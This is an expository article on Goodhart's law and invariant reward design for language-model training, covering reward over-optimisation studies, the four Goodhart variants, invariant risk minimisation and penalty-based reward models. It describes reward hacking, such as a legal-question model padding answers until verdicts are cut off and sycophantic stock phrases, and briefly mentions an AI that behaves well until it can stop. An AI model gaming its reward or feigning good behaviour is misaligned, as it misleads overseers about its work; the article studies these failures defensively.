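# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart: which variants an invariant reward can address

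## How an optimised reward comes apart from its target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control. In machine learning, the target V is what the designer wants from a system, and the proxy U is a score that the designer can compute and optimises instead. The error X is the gap between them, so U = V + X. Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy past the point where the target stops improving or begins to fall.

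One proposed remedy is an invariant reward, a proxy built on features that have the same relation to the target in every environment in a stated set. Whether it helps depends on which of several ways the proxy diverged from the target.

For example, in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Their proxy reward depended only on how an answer looked, not on whether it was right. A script counted the case citations, legal jargon terms and words in each answer. It converted each count into standard deviations above or below what the model wrote before training, capped each result at three in either direction, and added the three numbers with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3.

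Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a true reward that did not influence training. They prompted the model to end each answer with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The true reward was +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for an incorrect one, and 0 for an answer without a verdict. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

The line stayed flat even though the model had mostly stopped answering. On 320 fresh questions, the model before training gave a readable verdict 90% of the time and the right one 50% of the time. After training, it gave a readable verdict 10.9% of the time and the right one 7.2% of the time. The average was close to zero before training because the model did little better than chance, so right and wrong answers nearly cancelled. It was close to zero after training because most responses had no readable verdict.

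Most of the damage came from answers getting longer. The average answer grew from 136 tokens (word pieces) near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, against a hard limit of 256. The proxy kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold, and the model was supposed to give its verdict at the very end, where the limit could cut it off. Before training, the model correctly replied "Answer: Yes" to one question about a consumer contract. After training, it wrote 203 words about severability clauses and never reached a verdict.

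Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and they offer a proof that withholding the verdict is optimal under such a proxy. The proof is weaker than the name suggests, because the proxy gives equal scores to answers with the same citations, jargon and length, whether or not they contain a verdict. Abstention scores higher only where answers that give a verdict are shorter. Sahoo and Shenk also acknowledge that their run cannot distinguish a learned habit of not answering from truncation; a rerun with a higher token limit would settle this. They used one model, one random seed and one set of weights, so there is little reason to trust the exact figures beyond this run.

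### Reward models, policies and the distance between them

Sahoo and Shenk wrote their proxy by hand. For language models, the proxy is usually a learned reward model, used in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert warns that the last step is prone to over-optimisation because the reward is "at best a proxy objective".

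The preferences come in pairs. A rater reads a prompt x and two answers and picks a winner, y_w, over a loser, y_l. The reward model assigns each answer a score r(x, y), and the Bradley-Terry formula, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it out, turns two scores into the probability of the rater's choice:

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))]

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the one a rater chooses. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

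Only differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to every score changes no probability. A score of 5 therefore means nothing by itself. The formula also doesn't represent why an answer was chosen, so if longer answers won more often in the data, a reward model can fit those choices by giving longer answers higher scores.

The policy is the system whose answers are scored. The simplest way to optimise the proxy score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Sahoo and Shenk used a reinforcement learning method that drew eight answers to each question, then made those scoring above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

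Either way, the outputs drift from what the starting policy would have produced, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. Each answer from the optimised policy has one probability under that policy and another under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. At 2.5 nats, the optimised policy is typically about twelve times as likely as the starting policy to produce a given one of its own answers. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training to keep the policy close to the starting one.

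The standard formula for the divergence under best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. It gives 2.5 nats for n = 32 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, so about thirty times as many samples add only 3.4 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this expression, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n grows. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that n draws rarely contain a repeat, which is usually true of long free text but not of yes-or-no answers.

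In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the problem in a synthetic setting where they could measure the target directly. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies. When they optimised a proxy, the score from the large model first rose and then fell, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL divergence in the process, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing one optimisation method with another.

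A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. In the legal run, the logged divergence was only about 0.007 at step 45 of 476, but accuracy on 84 held-out questions had already dropped from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333.

### Four mechanisms

The shape of a curve that rises and then falls isn't enough to identify its cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, expanding a scheme Garrabrant proposed the year before. In the paper's model, a regulator, meaning whoever does the optimising, cannot observe the target and so accepts only states of the world whose proxy score reaches some threshold.

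Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. In the simplest model, the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the target value and X is normally distributed error independent of V. A very high score usually reflects both a high target value and a positive error, so the target value is usually lower than the score. If V and X are both normal with mean zero and equal variance, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected target value of 2. A higher score still means a higher expected target value, but the gain is smaller than the increase in score. Height helps in basketball, but a randomly chosen seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be good enough for a professional team.

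Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between reward and target no longer holds. In the simplest model, the target equals U plus one constant up to a breakpoint a, and U plus another, possibly far lower, constant beyond it. Data from below the breakpoint do not show the change. The relation may fail because the fitted model was too simple or because the world works differently at the extreme. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet, so a basketball scout who extrapolated from ordinary tall players would have been badly wrong about him.

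Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy. Suppose the target V causes the proxy U, and a regulator sets U directly. U goes up, but V doesn't change. For example, a coach who puts his team in high heels raises every player's measured height but slows them all down.

Adversarial Goodhart adds a second agent with a different goal, W. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest version, the regulator's proxy is again V + X. The agent knows this and chooses first, favouring states in which the product of W and X is large. Among the states that remain, a large positive X tends to come with a large W. When the regulator then picks the states with the highest proxy scores, it also picks those with the highest errors, and so tends to advance the agent's goal. In the simpler basketball case, a college player who knows that scouts want height overstates his own.

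Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection. The regulator chooses among existing states without changing them. Some of these states have proxy scores inflated by chance error, and others are unusual extremes. Both make up a larger share of what is selected as the threshold gets stricter. Best-of-n sampling is pure selection because it leaves the policy unchanged, and increasing n only makes the policy's rarer answers more likely to appear.

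Causal Goodhart does not occur when optimisation only selects among existing candidates. A coach who recruits tall players gets people who are tall for the usual reasons, so whatever linked height to ability in the population still links them in the recruits. Putting players in high heels makes them taller without that link to ability. Reinforcement learning on a language model can also break the link between a measure and its target, because it changes the process that produces the answers. It can make answers longer without adding whatever made the long answers in the training data good.

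Adversarial Goodhart requires more than one party because the damage starts with another agent's goal. Even if the regulator selects sensibly and doesn't intervene in anything, an agent who knows the proxy can arrange for states that suit the agent to score highly. Manheim and Garrabrant add that such an agent works through the other three mechanisms, by exploiting noise, pushing into extremes or intervening on causes. The adversarial category is therefore meant to overlap with the other three.

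### Where the borders are in doubt

One critic of the taxonomy objects that regressional Goodhart hardly counts as Goodhart at all, because in the noise model the proxy is as imperfect a measure after selection as it was before. Goodhart's remark was about a collapse, and here nothing collapses. The objection is a good one, and the regressional case also fails to meet Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition, which requires that optimisation cause a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. They concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, but they keep the regressional case and call it the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure. The category is still useful to anyone who has to predict target values from proxy scores.

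The same critic thinks the adversarial category is too broad. It covers an applicant who has learned what the hiring test measures, executives who inflate reported earnings to collect a bonus, and an AI system that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop. It is also defined by who acts, while regressional and extremal Goodhart are defined statistically, so one case can fall under two headings. The critic would keep the category but subdivide it.

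The dispute over the line between regressional and causal Goodhart matters more in practice. Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as the general case, in which a feature correlates with the target but selecting on the feature does not raise the target. They count noise as a special case, because it correlates with the proxy that contains it but has no effect on the target. In their example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces longer answers of the same quality.

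Manheim and Garrabrant would classify the effect by how the long answers came about. If a best-of-n filter picks them from an unchanged policy, many are still long because they are informative, and the shortfall is regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant state that selection under an overlooked common cause can worsen regressional or extremal effects but does not produce causal ones. If training teaches the policy to pad, length no longer depends on informativeness and the effect is causal. Their distinction is sharper than Gao and colleagues' reading, but that reading is also useful because it implies that part of what looks like noise in a reward model may be a feature such as length, which, unlike pure noise, a designer can identify and try to remove.

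Mateusz proposes a different typology in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis. The post traces every Goodhart failure to a mistaken belief about cause and effect, which may concern which variables influence which, what form the influence takes, or how the random part behaves. Manheim and Garrabrant disagree about causal Goodhart, which they write requires no uncertainty or misunderstanding, because the regulator's own action changes the relation. Their example is a planner who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to put windmills and must remember that windmills slow the wind. A planner who forgets this has a gap in his knowledge, as Mateusz's account predicts, so the example does little to support their claim.

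*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a division of Goodhart effects by outcome. The effect is benign when optimisation goes on helping, weak when it becomes useless, and strong when it does harm, depending on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. A designer can use this division to judge how bad things may get, but not to decide what to repair.

Real cases are also harder to classify than models. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* applies the taxonomy to personal power but reaches no conclusion about which variant fits. People may deceive a powerful person, which is clearly adversarial, but they may also concede arguments to that person more often without hostile intent.

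The variants often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, and the legal model shows two of them. Training raised its average answer length from 107 words to 193, pushing answers up against the token limit, where further words displaced the verdict. This is extremal Goodhart, with a breakpoint set by the designers. Training also raised the number of citations per answer about tenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609, although the reward did not depend on whether a citation supported the argument. This is causal Goodhart through direct manipulation of the measure. Neither result requires a second agent with its own goal, as adversarial Goodhart would.

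The regressional part is hard to find because the proxy had little relation to correctness from the start. Sahoo and Shenk computed a companion score that depended almost entirely on length, and it was slightly lower for correct answers even before training. A reward that ignored length would have removed the pressure to fill the token limit, but it would still have contained no information about whether the answer was right.

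## Stating which changes the reward should be invariant to

A reward that ignored length would be invariant to padding, but it could still respond to citations and jargon. Only a reward that gives every answer the same score is invariant to everything, and such a reward is useless. "Invariant" therefore has no definite meaning until the designer specifies which changes the reward should withstand and what should stay the same under them.

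Researchers have defined this invariance in three main ways: the relation between features and target is the same in every environment, the score stays the same when one named feature changes, or the optimal behaviour stays the same when the effects of actions change.

### The same relation in every environment

The idea of a relation that holds across environments comes from research on finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from data gathered under several conditions, such as measurements of gene activity with and without experimental interventions. They look for a set of features F for which

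V = g(F, noise)

with the same function g and the same distribution of noise in every environment, and with noise that is independent of F. The features themselves may be distributed in any way at all.

The direct causes of the target meet this condition as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself. Interventions elsewhere change how often those causes occur, but not how they produce the target. Indirect causes may not meet it, because someone can intervene on a step between them and the target. An incomplete list of direct causes may not meet it either.

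Other sets of features can pass the same test, especially if the environments hardly differ. Peters and colleagues note that if all environments are identical and the data are normally distributed, every subset of the features passes. The same problem can arise with a reward model. If ten groups of raters all like long answers to the same degree, comparing the groups will not reveal that length is spurious.

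Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended the idea to inputs such as images, for which nobody can write down a list of candidate causes. Their method looks for features, computed from the raw input, on top of which a single predictor is the best possible one in every environment at once. For the usual loss functions this means that

E[V | F = f] is the same in environments e and e′

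for every pair of environments and every feature value f that occurs in both. In their illustration, 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% do in a set from another country. The link between cows and grass is strong, but its strength varies, so features that include the background fail the test. The shape of the animal should pass it.

A numerical example in the same paper has a target V, a feature C that is a cause of V, and a feature S that is a consequence of V. C is normally distributed with variance σ², V is C plus noise of variance σ², and S is V plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of V from C alone is C, whatever σ² is. The best prediction from both features gives C a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and S a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), so the weight on S rises from 0.91 when σ² is 10 to 0.95 when σ² is 20.

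In the first of those environments, the second predictor is much more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.91 compared with 10 for the predictor that uses only C. But if somebody sets S to a million, the second predictor gives a prediction of about 909,000, even though the target and the prediction from C stay the same.

For these results, Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments to differ in any way in how the features arise, and to some extent in the noise around the target, as long as the average target value for given direct causes stays the same. This is a strong assumption for a reward designer, because it requires that some stable relation exists. Even if one does, a training method may not find it from a handful of environments.

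Invariance of this sort does not always improve on ordinary training. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in theory. Under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the average target for any given input stays the same, both methods approach the same predictor and neither has a clear advantage on limited data. If the inputs include a consequence of the target, or share a hidden common cause with it, ordinary training can stay biased however much data it gets. The distinction matters for Goodhart's law because pure selection on the reward produces covariate shift, whereas intervening on a feature can change the relation between inputs and target.

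### The same score when one feature changes

A designer may have data from only one environment but a definite suspicion about one feature. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined invariance for this situation. They were interested in stress tests, in which a tester edits an irrelevant part of a text and checks whether a model's prediction changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the definition to reward models. A reward r is counterfactually invariant to a spurious feature S if

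r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if S had taken the value z and nothing else had been altered except through S. The features that Wang and colleagues name include length and agreement with the user's mistaken claims.

The definition applies to individual answers, whereas invariance across environments applies to averages over many answers, so the two can differ on what should be invariant. Veitch and colleagues point out that if reviews come from several websites, a predictor of review quality need not give a review the same score as the version that would have been written for another site.

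Counterfactual invariance is hard to check because nobody observes both T(z) and T(z′). As Wang and colleagues remark, it is very hard to turn an answer of length 100 into the answer of length 50 that would have existed instead. Shortening an answer usually removes some of its content, so more than the length changes. Researchers therefore settle for a statistical pattern that any counterfactually invariant reward must show, although a reward can show it without being invariant.

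The independence condition that an invariant score must satisfy depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the text causes the label. Veitch and colleagues show that if a hidden common cause links the label to the review's sentiment, an invariant score must be statistically independent of sentiment. When a reviewer chooses a star rating and then writes a text to explain it, the label causes the text, and an invariant score must be independent of the named feature only among texts with the same label. In general a score cannot satisfy both conditions, and a designer who enforces the wrong one may discard useful information without achieving invariance.

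Even the right invariance requirement can discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review whose extra detail makes it more helpful. A predictor that is counterfactually invariant to enthusiasm cannot use that detail, even if detail helps readers everywhere. Similarly, an answer scored by a reward model may be longer because it contains an extra correct step. The designer has to decide whether "invariant to length" means ignoring the word count or ignoring everything that the extra words made possible.

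In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can list every feature a policy might exploit. Their method splits the reward model's representation into a causal part, which determines the score, and a non-causal part, which is trained to carry as little information about preferences as possible. They report that the resulting rewards are less sensitive to length and flattery.

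The objection is fair, but the method's training objective does not fully remove the need to state which changes the reward should be invariant to. If raters chose longer answers more often, length predicts preferences in the data. Because the objective pushes predictive information out of the non-causal part, length can end up in the causal part. The method also limits how much information the causal part can hold. This may exclude some irrelevant features, but it cannot identify a spurious feature that improves prediction throughout the training data. Identifying such a feature requires something outside those data, such as a second environment or the designer's judgement.

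### The same behaviour when actions lead elsewhere

For an agent that acts over many steps, the thing that changes may be the effect of its actions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for rewards inferred from an expert's demonstrations. Many different rewards explain the same demonstrations. If r is one of them, then so is

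r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and Φ any function of the state. The added terms pay the agent for entering states with a high Φ and charge it for leaving them. Over a long run the payments cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, so they do not alter which behaviour is best.

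A learned reward causes problems when it depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads. The part of the reward for the next state is then based on where the action used to lead. If a corridor once led to the goal but now ends at a wall, the agent still gets rewarded for walking down it.

An environment's dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows an action. Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled for a stated set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and the states meet a condition on how they connect to each other. Then a learned reward that also depends only on the state, and that produces optimal behaviour in training, is disentangled for all dynamics. Fu and colleagues also prove the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state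 to be disentangled for all dynamics.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests whether a learned reward still works after the environment changes. In a small maze, an opening was moved from one side of a wall to the other after the reward was learned. Only the state-only reward consistently led a newly trained agent to the goal. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the agent to take the old route, which was now blocked. In another test, two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forward and scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a policy copied from the original demonstrations and 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward therefore transferred, but training on it worked much less well than training on the true reward.

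*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) adds a causal invariance penalty to reward learning and tests the learned rewards on five simulated control tasks with altered dynamics. The penalised rewards did better than unpenalised ones. A reward model that scores one finished answer has no dynamics of this kind, so the environment and counterfactual definitions of invariance matter more for ordinary language-model training.

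### When the average reward can be trusted

A designer who optimises a reward wants to know whether a higher score still means what it did before optimisation. Existing theorems come close to answering this. For example, Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best one in certain new domains. But their proof assumes that the overall distribution of the target stays the same, and optimising a reward is meant to change that distribution.

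The following short derivation is this text's own. Let F stand for the features that the reward uses, and let the reward be the average target value for outputs with those features in the training data:

R = E[V | F].

Suppose that optimisation leaves this conditional average unchanged, and produces only feature values that lie within the support, the range that the training data cover. Then, taking all averages over the optimised outputs,

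average of V = average of E[V | F]

average of E[V | F] = average of R.

The first line holds for any distribution, because averaging V within groups that share the same features, and then across those groups, gives the overall average of V. The second line holds because the average of V within each group still equals R. The result does not depend on how hard anyone optimises. For example, if the average reward rises from 1 to 3, the average of V also rises from 1 to 3.

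The argument has three premises. Calibration means that R was the average target value for given features in the training data. A stable relation means that this average is still correct after optimisation. Support means that the training data contained feature values like those that optimisation produces. An invariant reward is meant to secure the stable relation, but does not by itself ensure calibration or support. The environment definition shows this limit, because it compares averages only at feature values that occur in both environments.

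Selecting answers by the reward alone preserves the stable relation. Best-of-n sampling, for example, chooses an answer by its reward R, which depends only on the features, so it cannot favor higher or lower target values among answers with the same features. Best-of-n therefore does not create a gap between average reward and average target for a calibrated reward fitted to the same policy's outputs, even if that reward relies on spurious features.

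Regressional Goodhart can break calibration. In the earlier noise model with equal variances, a high raw score overstates the target. Using half the raw score as the reward restores calibration, but selection still gains less than it would without noise. Errors in fitting a reward to limited data have a similar effect, because the model is more likely to overestimate the highest-scoring answer than most others.

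Calibration also depends on the training loss. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a scorer meant to estimate the probability that an answer is acceptable. If the designer weights errors on acceptable answers four times as heavily as errors on unacceptable ones, the score that minimises expected loss for an answer with a 50% chance of being acceptable is 80%. The ranking of answers stays the same, but the scores no longer predict the success rate. Gans recommends, at least where users can apply probabilities correctly, that designers first train for accurate probabilities and only then account for which errors matter more.

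A Bradley-Terry reward model is not calibrated in the required sense either. The arbitrary constant in its scores is harmless by itself, since the change in average reward would still match the change in average target. But the scores must also be on the same scale as the target. Bradley-Terry training fits the odds of a rater's choice, so a designer with a different target, such as the share of correct answers, has to show separately that the scores match its scale.

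Extremal Goodhart violates the premise that answers stay within the support of the training data. Outside it, the data don't determine the average target value that R is supposed to estimate, so the reward model extrapolates. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relation between a feature and the target, which was assumed to be stable. For example, if someone pads answers to 500 words, the 500-word answers are no longer only those that needed that length, and their average quality changes.

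Adversarial Goodhart can break any of the premises, because the other agent can use any of the other mechanisms. It can even break the stable relation between features and target value without changing any features. If an agent knows, from information the reward does not use, which answers the reward overestimates, and submits only those, the average target value for given features falls.

The guarantee is that the reward forecasts V accurately, not that optimising it leads to the best possible outcome. A constant reward equal to the average of V in training satisfies the guarantee as long as optimisation does not change that average, but it does not help choose between answers. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that a prediction that uses no features is invariant but weak. The guarantee also applies only to averages, so a single high-scoring answer can still be bad.

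### What invariance costs and what it protects

A two-feature example, also this text's own, quantifies the trade-off. Let V have a standard normal distribution. The reward can use two noisy readings of V: C, which is V plus error of variance 1, and S, which is V plus error of variance 0.25. The errors are normal and independent of V and of each other. The optimiser may be able to manipulate S but not C. Unlike the C in Arjovsky and colleagues' example, C here does not cause the target. It stands in for a causal feature only because its relation to V holds in both environments considered here, one where S is left alone and one where the optimiser sets it.

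The best use of both readings weights each by the inverse of its error variance, which is 1 for C and 4 for S. Before seeing either, the best guess for V is its mean of zero, and this guess gets a weight of 1 because V has variance 1. The weighted average is

R = (0 + C + 4S)/6 = (C + 4S)/6,

which has a correlation of 0.91 with V. The invariant reward drops S. It gives the prior guess and C equal weight, so it is C/2, and its correlation with V is 0.71.

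Suppose we draw 100 candidates and keep the one with the highest reward, without changing S. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. Because each reward is calibrated and V has variance 1, the standard deviation of each reward equals its correlation with V. The winning reward therefore averages 0.91 × 2.51 ≈ 2.29 when the designer uses both readings, and 0.71 × 2.51 ≈ 1.77 when the designer uses only C. By the guarantee, the winners' target values have the same averages. Using S therefore raises the winner's average target value by about 0.52, even though the designer might call S spurious.

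Suppose instead that the optimiser sets S at random, independently of V, with the same variance of 1.25. The reward (C + 4S)/6 then has a variance of (2 + 16 × 1.25)/36, or 0.61, and a standard deviation of 0.78. The winner's reward averages 0.78 × 2.51 = 1.96, but 91% of the variance in the reward comes from S, which is unrelated to V. The covariance between V and the reward is only 1/6, so each extra point of reward corresponds to an expected increase in V of (1/6)/0.61, or 0.27 points. The winner's V therefore averages 1.96 × 0.27 = 0.53. Under the invariant reward, the winner's V still averages 1.77, because that reward doesn't depend on S.

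| Reward | S left alone: average reward of winner | S left alone: average V of winner | S set independently: average reward of winner | S set independently: average V of winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C + 4S)/6 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 0.53 |
| C/2 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Even after the manipulation, the reward that uses both readings gives a higher score than the invariant one, so a designer who chose by score would pick the wrong reward.

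Forecast errors across all candidates follow the same pattern. The reward that uses both readings has a mean squared error of 0.17 when S is sound and 1.28 when it is not, and the latter is worse than the error of 1 from always guessing zero. The invariant reward has an error of 0.5 in both cases. Ahuja and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor has the lowest possible worst-case squared error if, in at least one environment, the features it leaves out add nothing to those it uses, as in the manipulated environment here.

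Manipulation that raises S equally for every candidate does not do this kind of damage. If the optimiser adds 3 to every S, the ranking stays the same and the winner's target value still averages 2.29. The average reward rises to 4.29, so the forecast is wrong even though the choice is still good. Selection gets worse when manipulation varies between candidates for reasons unrelated to their quality. Reinforcement learning adds another danger, because a policy that can easily raise S is under less pressure to improve anything else.

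The example also shows why the form of invariance matters. The reward C/2 does not change when someone alters S alone, but it is still correlated with S because both depend on V. Making the reward statistically independent of S would require subtracting everything the two readings share. The best such reward is proportional to C − 0.8S, and its correlation with V is only 0.18. Using it to choose the best of 100 candidates would yield an average V of 0.46, which is lower than the average under manipulation for the reward that uses both readings. The reward here should instead be independent of S among candidates with the same V, as C/2 is. Veitch and colleagues' result implies this condition when the target causes the features.

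Experiments show the same trade-off, though less neatly. In one test, Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether Amazon reviews were helpful, using data in which only 30% of positive reviews counted as helpful. The ordinary classifier relied on sentiment, and its accuracy fell below chance on new data in which the share was 80%. Classifiers trained with the appropriate invariance penalty performed better on the new data but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

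Fu and colleagues also found that restricting the reward lowered performance on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, when the dynamics did not change. An agent trained with an unrestricted learned reward scored 1,839.8, and one trained with a state-only reward scored 891.9. On another task, Swimmer, the restriction made no difference.

Whether to make a reward invariant to a feature therefore depends on how likely that feature is to be manipulated. In the two-feature example, dropping S lowers the average target value by 0.52 points if nobody manipulates S, and raises it by 1.24 points if the optimiser sets S at random. The invariant reward gives the better average result once the chance of manipulation exceeds about 29%. This threshold doesn't depend on how many candidates the designer draws.

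## Training an invariant reward and reading its results

In the two-feature example, the designer could drop S. Features can't be dropped this way from a reward model, because it reads whole answers and training teaches it to use anything in them that helps predict the raters' choices. To make it invariant, the designer usually has to supply information that the preferences lack. Depending on the method, this may be the name of a spurious feature, a list of the qualities that make answers good, examples of bad answers that score well, or a record of which data came from which environment.

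### Penalising a named feature

Wang and colleagues assume that the designer can name a spurious feature and measure it in every training answer. Their method sorts the answers into bins by that feature, for example by length, and trains the reward model to minimise

preference loss + λ × (sum, over pairs of bins, of the distance between their reward distributions).

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for less dependence on the feature. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. It compares a smooth function's average over the rewards in one bin with its average over the rewards in the other, and takes the largest squared difference across a large family of such functions. If the family is rich enough, the distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the penalty also applies to bins that have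 the same average reward but a different spread.

With fine enough bins, a penalty of zero means the reward is statistically independent of the feature. In the causal diagram that Wang and colleagues assume, this independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. The reward C − 0.8S from the two-feature example would incur no penalty, yet raising S by one point while holding C fixed would lower the reward by 0.8. A policy optimised against this reward would learn to lower S.

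The diagram may also be wrong. If careful writers produce longer and more accurate answers, accuracy correlates with length even though length does not cause it, and the penalty removes some of the credit for accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately within the chosen answers and within the rejected answers, so chosen answers can be longer on average and still score higher.

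The researchers tested both the unconditional and the conditional penalty by training Llama-3 8B, an open language model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. One test measured sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Each prompt gave a question and the user's hesitant guess at the answer. The chosen answer opened with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of training pairs, and the rejected answer did in the other 20%. After training, the researchers drew 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

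These percentages do not show how often the phrase appeared. A policy that used it in 97% of its answers, independently each time, would use it in all 50 answers on only about 22% of prompts. Usage probably varied between prompts, so the true rate may be far lower. The user's guess was always correct, so "Yes, you are right" was true every time, and the test measured use of a stock phrase rather than willingness to endorse mistakes.

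For length, Wang and colleagues compared trained policies with the starting policy on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. The penalised rewards produced better win rates than an ordinary reward with a length penalty, although the paper reports these results as curves rather than in a table. When they used the reward models to rank 50 answers per prompt, a larger λ moved shorter answers up the ranking. This shows that the preference for length weakened, but not that it reached zero. A reward that favours short answers would also fail to be invariant to length.

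One test used customer reviews, with the training data altered so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food or price. A bias score measured how much mentioning the concept pushed the model towards a positive verdict. For price in Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty cut this score from 18.9 to 0.5, and accuracy on reviews that did not mention price rose from 59% to 97%. On IMDB film reviews, it also reduced the bias, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional penalty raised that accuracy to 88.0% but left more bias than the conditional penalty did. On Amazon shoe reviews, the conditional penalty was more accurate. Theory is little help in choosing between the two penalties here, because the conditional penalty groups reviews by whether the verdict is correct, whereas the condition that Veitch and colleagues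 derived for star ratings groups them by whether the review is positive.

The last test measured discrimination, meaning how much a person's gender, race or age shifted the model's decisions on questions such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. Wang and colleagues trained on preference data that mentioned demographic traits, which they grouped into 60 bins. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But some individual effects got worse. On questions testing explicit discrimination, the effect of age rose from 0.007 under the ordinary reward to 0.018 under either penalty. On those testing implicit discrimination, the conditional penalty raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

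### Training on rewritten answers

A designer who cannot list the spurious features may still be able to say what makes an answer good. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Crome for this situation. A large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to improve or worsen one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a causal pair in which the better answer is known.

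Crome also creates ties. It takes two answers, places them under an unrelated question, and tells the reward model that neither is better. If one answer about tides is longer and clearer than another, that should not matter when the question is about income tax. For a score difference Δ between the two answers, the loss on such a pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)).

This loss is smallest when the scores are equal, and for large differences it grows by about half a point for each extra point of difference.

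The ties train the reward model to ignore length and polish when both answers are useless, but they don't prevent it from using length when the answers are on topic. The causal pairs don't prevent this either, because a rewrite that supplies missing facts will usually be longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features can change along with causal ones and rely on the ties to counteract this.

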